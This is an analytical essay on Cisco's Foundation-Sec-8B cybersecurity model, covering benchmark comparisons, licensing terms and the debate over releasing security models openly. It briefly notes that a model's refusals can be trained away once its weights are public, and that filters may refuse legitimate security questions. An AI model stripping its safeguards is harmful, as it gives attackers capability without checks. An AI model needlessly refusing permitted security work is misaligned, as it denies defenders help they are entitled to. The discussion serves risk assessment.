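The most useful outside check of the April model is *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Khalifa University, the University of Bonn and the University of Milan. They ran the model 5-shot on nine security tests alongside Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and their own model, also called RedSage, which they built on Qwen3-8B-Base. CWET, KCV and MAET are parts of SECURE, one of the tests Cisco had rejected in April. All scores are percentages.

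| Test | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | RedSage-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench-RCM | 75.4 | 65.8 | 63.5 | 78.4 |
| CTIBench-MCQA | 62.4 | 61.1 | 68.8 | 71.0 |
| CyberMetric-500 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| MMLU computer security | 80.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 87.0 |
| SecBench | 69.9 | 72.8 | 82.8 | 81.8 |
| SecEval | 55.6 | 54.3 | 75.6 | 75.8 |
| SECURE, CWET | 88.0 | 86.3 | 92.7 | 93.2 |
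| SECURE, KCV | 84.4 | 83.7 | 75.1 | 87.2 |
| SECURE, MAET | 89.8 | 87.7 | 93.8 | 94.0 |
| Mean | 76.9 | 75.4 | 80.8 | 84.6 |

The RCM result of 75.4% is very close to the 75.26% in Cisco's model card and well above the 72.0% in its technical report. The score for Llama 3.1 8B is also closer to Cisco's launch figure. So the launch figures are at least reproducible, though Cisco never reconciled them with its report. The lead over Llama is 9.6 points here, compared with about 9 in both of Cisco's accounts.

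Most of Cisco's improvement over Llama comes from one test, RCM. On the other eight, Foundation-Sec-8B averages 77.1% and Llama averages 76.6%. The gain on MCQA is 1.3 points, compared with 3.9 in Cisco's report, and could be due to chance.

Qwen3-8B-Base, which has no special security training, beat Foundation-Sec-8B on seven of the nine tests. Suryanto and colleagues note that it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1, and conclude that the choice of starting model matters a great deal. They had an interest in that conclusion because they were promoting a rival built on Qwen, but Cisco's own tests of the Reasoning version show the same pattern on general security knowledge.

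The RedSage experiments also help explain where RCM gains come from. One version, trained only on security pages filtered from FineWeb, about 11.7 billion tokens with some general text mixed in, scored 4.1 points higher than Qwen on RCM. Another, trained only on a hand-picked collection of less than a billion tokens that included established security catalogues, scored 15.1 points higher than Qwen. Cisco's corpus contained both kinds of text. If the same holds for Llama, the vulnerability records and catalogues probably did more for Cisco's RCM score than the web crawl.

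Adding general text to the training data may have limited the forgetting. Suryanto and colleagues mixed educational web pages into their filtered data at a ratio of 30%, and RedSage-8B-Base scored 0.9 points lower than Qwen on the full MMLU test. In the same tests, Foundation-Sec-8B scored 2.7 points lower than Llama. The two projects differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

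### Why Llama's score on RCM keeps changing

Cisco's three technical reports give three RCM scores for Llama 3.1 8B: 63.0%, 55.8% and 53.1%. The RedSage paper adds two more.

| Source | Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Examples in the prompt | Llama (%) | Cisco's model of the same type (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kassianik and colleagues | base | five | 63.0 | 72.0 | 9.0 |
| Suryanto and colleagues | base | five | 65.8 | 75.4 | 9.6 |
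| Weerawardhena and colleagues | chat | none | 55.8 | 69.2 | 13.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | chat | none | 53.1 | 70.4 | 17.3 |
| Suryanto and colleagues | chat | none | 58.3 | 69.4 | 11.1 |

Llama's score fell from 63.0% to 55.8% when testing switched from the base model with five examples to the chat model with none. Its drop from 55.8% to 53.1% is harder to explain, because both tests used the chat model without examples, at the same temperature. Yang and colleagues took the answer only from the last line of each response, so a correct answer anywhere else counted as wrong. They blame this rule for the low scores of DeepHat, another security model, which fell from 66.4% on RCM in August to 43.4% in January. But they also write that every other model followed the rule, and they don't discuss Llama's smaller drop.

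For the two chat models, Cisco's lead on RCM is therefore between 11 and 17 points, depending on the test conditions. The loss on MMLU varies too, from 7.7 points in August to 3.8 in January and 3.2 in the RedSage tests. Scores from different papers shouldn't be compared when they differ by only a few points.

### A classifier with 125 million parameters

In March 2026 Mosievskiy, an independent researcher, matched Cisco's best RCM score with RoBERTa, an older and far smaller language model with 125 million parameters (*Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification*, 2026). Mosievskiy used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label about 319,000 CVE descriptions for roughly $395, then trained RoBERTa on 234,770 of them after removing every CVE that appears in CTIBench. Training took about four hours on one consumer graphics card.

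The classifier scored 75.6% on RCM, with a 95% confidence interval of 72.8% to 78.2%. Cisco's Reasoning version scored 75.3%, with an interval of 72.5% to 77.9%. The intervals overlap almost completely, and Mosievskiy claims only that the two models are competitive. Mosievskiy also points out that Cisco's models can do many other jobs, whereas the classifier can only choose one of 205 CWE categories.

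A simple statistical model based on word frequencies scored 84.9% on Mosievskiy's test set, compared with 87.4% for the classifier. That set is easier than RCM because it contains only entries where Claude and the official record agree. Still, the result suggests that for many vulnerabilities, a few words in the description are enough to identify the category.

The remaining errors are often answers that give a broader or narrower category of the same weakness than the answer key does. When Mosievskiy accepted these answers too, the classifier's RCM score rose from 75.6% to 86.5%. The effect was largest for CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write), where the classifier got only 24.2% of items right under the strict rule, mostly because it named a more specific type of overflow. A lead of a few points on RCM may therefore reflect only labelling habits.

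The small classifier is the more sensible choice for a company that only wants to sort vulnerabilities into categories. Foundation-Sec-8B makes more sense for someone who needs one local model for several tasks, but in that role it competes with general models such as Qwen3-8B.

### Antares, Claude Mythos and Sec-ACE

Cisco released its next open models, called Antares, on 21 July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Cisco releases Antares, open-weight small models for locating code vulnerabilities*, 2026). They have the narrower purpose of locating flaws in a program's source code, and companies can run them on their own machines. Cisco claims that they beat Gemini and GPT-class systems at this task and are faster and far cheaper (Constantin, *Cisco’s tiny open-weight AI hunts bugs, beating Gemini*, 2026). The comparison is Cisco's own, but the claim is plausible given the RCM results, where small models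 did well once they had been trained for one well-defined task.

In November 2026, Chang and Varakantam (2026) announced in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that Cisco would use Claude Mythos, a large, general commercial model from Anthropic, in its AI Defense product. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone else does. This work is open-ended, unlike assigning a category to a written description.

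Cisco's newest benchmark measures open-ended work of this kind. Cisco (2025) had promised a set of tests based on "real-world, practitioner-defined security tasks" in its April 2025 launch post. On 2 December 2026, *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,294 challenges for AI agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps. Each agent gets a goal and an isolated workspace with files, code or running services. It can inspect evidence, run commands and recover from failed attempts until it submits a result or reaches its resource limit.

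Most challenges are capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. In the others, agents break into live test systems, investigate intrusions or repair flaws described in GitHub security advisories. A program checks flags and answers. For repairs, a language model judges whether the patch fixes the flaw. The benchmark separately records whether a known exploit still works and whether the patched software passes its hidden tests.

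The leaderboard covers 28 models. 商傳媒's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the best results as of 10 November.

| Type of work | Size | Best model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF puzzles | 850 challenges | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9 |
| Live exploitation | 229 challenges | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9 |
| Defensive investigation | 37 scenarios, 325 questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6 |
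| Repairing vulnerabilities | 178 challenges | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7 |

Large commercial models lead in all four types of work. The cost per call on the CTF puzzles ranged from $0.06 to $3.84, but 商傳媒 reports no direct link between cost and performance. Judging by its name, GPT-6 Cyber is a large model adapted for security, so specialisation isn't limited to small models.

Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B to supply security knowledge rather than to operate tools, so these rankings don't test it directly. They do show how much the field's idea of a good security model has changed since April 2025, when Cisco's evidence consisted of multiple-choice questions and CWE numbers. Ashish Goel of Stanford, whom Yang and Karbasi quote in support of Sec-ACE, says that people other than model developers should maintain such benchmarks. Cisco is itself a model developer, with Foundation-Sec-8B and Antares,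 but it has published the tasks and code for others to check.

### Evidence that people use the model

Yang and colleagues give one sign of practical use inside Cisco in the acknowledgements of their January 2026 report, where they thank Omar Santos and Cisco's incident response team as partners in the "adoption of the model in real-world use cases". This shows that a working security team was involved, but they don't describe the tasks, the number of users or any measured benefit, such as time saved or more attacks caught.

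Cisco also promotes the model to customers. In conference slides, Cisco (2026) proposed using it in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, but did not describe a deployment. The slides also state that fine-tuning a large language model is less efficient than having several agents work together, which seems odd given that Cisco released the base model for others to fine-tune.

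Use in research is much easier to document. The RedSage and CyberPal teams both ran Cisco's models as comparisons for their own.

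## The debate over releasing security models openly

### What Cisco opened

Anyone can download Foundation-Sec-8B's parameters and tokenizer, but Cisco kept the training text private. Suryanto and colleagues compared seven security model projects and found that only two, their own RedSage and Trend Micro's Primus, had both open weights and open data. They argue that withholding data and pipelines makes results hard to reproduce. Nobody outside Cisco can check Foundation-Sec-8B's training text for test questions or see how much of it explains how to carry out attacks.

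There is no sign that Cisco released the training pipeline it promised at launch. It did publish FAITH, the evaluation code that Yang and colleagues used to test the Reasoning version. Outsiders can run this code, but two of the ten security tests in their report are proprietary, including CWE-Prediction, the one with newer vulnerabilities. Cisco later released a blueprint for AI agents that evaluate software security, which *Announcing Foundry Security Spec* introduced in May 2026. The blueprint doesn't cover how Cisco trained Foundation-Sec-8B.

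### Two licences

The copy of Cisco's model card on Hugging Face lists the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and sell a work with few conditions. Cisco's page for a compressed copy of the model, *Foundation-Sec-8B-Q8_0-GGUF*, lists the same licence. But Cisco could only license its own contribution. The licence entry for the chat version, *Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct* (2025), refers to a separate notice. In the notice for an updated chat version, Cisco explains that Llama 3.1 remains under Meta's licence and that only Cisco's changes are under Apache 2.0.

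Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B by adjusting the parameters of a Meta model, so in practice nobody can use Cisco's changes without Meta's parameters. Anyone who uses the model almost certainly has to follow Meta's terms too.

Meta gives the licence terms in full on its *Llama-3.1-405B* model page. Anyone who distributes a model derived from Llama 3.1 must include a copy of the licence, display the words "Built with Llama" and put "Llama" at the start of the model's name. These requirements explain the awkward full name of Cisco's model, and probably why "Built with Llama" appears in a launch post that otherwise plays down the connection. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out need separate permission from Meta.

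Unlike Apache 2.0, Meta's terms also restrict what people may do with the model. They ban creating malware or anything else that could interfere with a computer system. They also ban uses related to operating critical infrastructure if those uses pose a risk of death or injury. It isn't clear whether the second ban covers a power company that uses the model to sort security alerts, but such a company should ask a lawyer before relying on the Apache label. When Cisco announced the Instruct version, it wrongly told readers they could run it with "no licensing constraints".

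The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, describes Meta's licence as "bespoke" and notes that nothing is known about Llama 3.1's training data. Even if Cisco published its whole corpus, most of the text used to train the model would remain undisclosed. "Open weights" is therefore a better description than "open source", the term Cisco often uses.

### Cisco's case for release

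Cisco's most practical argument is that defenders can run the model on their own machines. It takes up about 16 GB of memory, or about 8.5 GB in Cisco's compressed copy. Maggi and Gioia tell customers that it runs on a laptop, but they recommend Cisco's AI servers for shared use.

This argument is sound, but a model on an isolated network soon goes out of date. Cisco warns in the model card that the model may lack information about flaws found after its training cutoff in April 2025, and recommends supplying it with current threat data. On an isolated network, somebody has to bring that data in. Maggi and Gioia call this kind of set-up "expensive, and difficult". The argument for local use also applies to open-weight models in general. A team that wants to keep its data private could run Qwen3-8B, which beat Cisco's models on many of the tests described earlier.

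Cisco also argued that security teams need to adapt their models and control which version they run. A company that sells access to a closed model can raise its price or withdraw it, and customers then have to rebuild and retest whatever depended on it. A downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it, which helps a team that has spent months checking how the model behaves.

The argument about refusals is weaker. The chat and reasoning versions refuse some requests, and Cisco recommends adding a filter that blocks more. Legitimate security questions could then be refused again, which is the problem Cisco set out to solve. Weerawardhena and colleagues don't report how often the Instruct version or the filter rejects such questions.

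Kassianik and colleagues at Cisco respond to the worry about misuse by arguing that "serious threat actors" don't need Cisco's model, because they have the computing power and data to train their own. They also write that releasing the model will "level the playing field" for defenders. They cite no evidence for the claim about attackers, but it is plausible, because a government or a large criminal group could easily afford a training run as small as Cisco's. An attacker could also have used Trend Micro's published corpus instead of building a crawler.

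But the argument covers only attackers who can train a model. Less skilled attackers can't, so they might benefit from a finished one. To show that release is safe in their case, Cisco would have to argue that the model gives them little they couldn't already get elsewhere.

### Attack knowledge and the limits of control

Cisco's training data included red-team playbooks and write-ups of exploits. Analysts need this material to recognise attacks, but it could also help someone plan one.

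Cisco tried to separate legitimate uses from harmful ones in the model card. The intended uses include simulating attacks, predicting an attacker's next steps and "generating red-team attack plans". The excluded uses include writing malware, creating phishing messages and developing attack plans against specific organisations. But a real red team always works against a specific organisation, usually its own employer or a client, so the last exclusion, read literally, rules out part of a job Cisco recommends the model for. Permission separates a red team from a criminal, and Cisco admits in the card that the model can't verify who its users are or what they intend.

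In the post announcing the Instruct version, Cisco said its own product security groups had used it to simulate attack paths and "craft custom payloads", meaning the code or data an attacker delivers to a target. This is normal work for people testing their own products, but the same output would be just as useful to someone attacking a product without permission.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, close accounts and change the safeguards later. Cisco gave up these options when it published the weights. A copy on Hugging Face, for example, sits under another user's name and would remain available if Cisco deleted the original. The Reasoning version's page shows 8,197 downloads in one month, but Cisco can't tell from that count who has the model or what they do with it. Anyone with the weights can also train a copy further until it stops refusing harmful requests.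 The April base model wouldn't need this extra training because it wasn't trained to refuse in the first place.

There seems to be no published criticism of Cisco's decision to release Foundation-Sec-8B, so the objections in this section apply to open security models in general. One reader did question the model's usefulness, though not its release, in a comment under Cisco's launch post, writing that an ordinary AI model could already do everything Cisco had suggested.

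### What Cisco tested for safety

Kassianik and colleagues considered using CyberSecEval 3, a set of tests from Meta that covers eight kinds of risk, including spear phishing (deceptive messages aimed at a particular person) and autonomous attacks. They left it out because they wanted to measure security knowledge, and they describe the suite as a test of "model robustness". That is a fair reason to exclude tests of whether outsiders can trick a model, but it's less convincing for tests of autonomous attacks, which measure how much a model can do for an attacker.

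The Instruct version is better suited to such tests than the base model, but Weerawardhena and colleagues didn't run CyberSecEval 3 on it either. They thank a colleague for developing a "safe model release strategy" but don't describe it.

Cisco tested the Instruct version on 400 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests on many subjects, only some of which involve computers. It also tested the model with LlamaGuard, a separate Meta model that checks requests and answers for harmful content. Cisco later gave similar figures for the Reasoning version on its model page, *Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning*, along with a score for Meta's chat model. A higher score means the model refused or safely answered more of the requests.

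| Model | Alone (%) | With LlamaGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.75 | not reported |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | 92 | 99 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | 93 | 98.25 |

For the Instruct version, these scores mean that about 32 of the 400 requests got an unsafe answer without the filter, and about four with it. Cisco recommends using the filter, but it is a separate download, and someone who wants harmful answers will leave it out.

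The Instruct version's lead over Meta's model is surprising because Weerawardhena and colleagues write that the Instruct version had no dedicated safety alignment beyond basic instruction-tuning. Its default instructions may explain the lead, since they improved safety in the researchers' internal tests, but users can change or delete them. Weerawardhena and colleagues also say they didn't train the Instruct version to resist deliberate attempts to get around its refusals. The Reasoning version did have some safety examples in its training data, but Yang and colleagues also link its strong safety performance to "appropriate system prompts and guardrails".

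These scores measure how willing a model is to answer a plainly harmful request, not how useful its answer would be. A weak model could answer every HarmBench prompt without giving an attacker anything of value, while a highly capable one could refuse them all and still be dangerous to release, because people can remove the refusals and keep the capability. To measure the danger, researchers would need to give people or AI agents realistic attack tasks in a closed test environment, with and without the model, and compare how often they succeed. Cisco has not published such a test for any of the three versions.

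### How much help the model adds

Defenders of open release reply that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the extra risk a model creates beyond what people can already do with existing tools. For a given attacker and task, the added help is roughly

added help = success rate with the model − success rate with the best existing tools

By this measure, a model can contain a lot of dangerous knowledge and add almost nothing if that knowledge is already easy to find. The comparison also covers the less skilled attackers whom Cisco's argument left out, because they too have access to finished models and search engines.

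Nobody has measured either success rate for Foundation-Sec-8B, but Cisco's benchmark results offer some indirect evidence. The uncensored WhiteRabbitNeo models were already available to download in April 2025. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, the 70B version beat Foundation-Sec-8B on three of the four security benchmarks and trailed by only 0.9 points on the fourth, CTIBench-RCM. The 70B model needs much more powerful hardware, so Cisco's model may still have helped someone with only a laptop. But that person could also have used WhiteRabbitNeo's 8B version, which matched Foundation-Sec-8B on CyberMetric-500 and scored slightly higher on SecBench.

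Foundation-Sec-8B improved most clearly on Llama at naming the category of a known vulnerability. This helps a defender organise a backlog of flaws but does little for an attacker, who needs to find a flaw the target hasn't fixed and write code that exploits it.

Kassianik and colleagues say they didn't design the model for coding. On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, Weerawardhena and colleagues later measured 84.3% for the Instruct version, 86.4% for Meta's chat model and 95.0% for DeepHat, WhiteRabbitNeo's successor. HumanEval doesn't test attack code, but someone who wanted a small model to write it would have had little reason to choose Cisco's.

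Foundation-Sec-8B probably added little risk beyond that of existing tools. But each new release becomes one of the existing tools against which people judge the next, so a long series of releases could greatly increase what attackers can do, even if each one looked harmless at the time. Marginal risk also depends on what a model can do, so a favourable judgement about an 8B knowledge model doesn't extend to larger models that can operate tools.

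### How 2026 raised the stakes

In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

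In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards send some requests to a weaker model instead. A company can enforce this only on servers it controls, so the method wouldn't work for open weights.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it in October, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Cisco did nearly the opposite, giving extra weight to text on attackers' techniques. Users can't switch off Moonshot's safeguard by changing the model's instructions, because the model never learned the material, though further training could put some of it back.

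The removal lowered Kimi's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous model had scored only 33%. Most of the improvement remained, which suggests that it came from general skills such as programming and planning. If so, filtering attack text out of a large model or adding it to a small one has a limited effect on how dangerous the model is.

Also in October, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) how far downloadable models trail the best closed ones. If that gap holds, restricting a powerful model gives defenders about half a year to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a comparable one. Only organisations that have access to the restricted model, or receive fixes from those that do, benefit from that time. Defenders without access have the strongest claim to capable open models, but attackers can download those models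 too.

These decisions concern far more capable models than Foundation-Sec-8B, and they make its release look less risky than it might have in April 2025. But Kassianik and colleagues listed a larger model, coding ability and tool use as next steps, and Cisco said in the Instruct announcement that a 70B version was on the way. Each of these would make a model more useful for real attacks, so Cisco would need to test offensive capability directly before publishing the weights.
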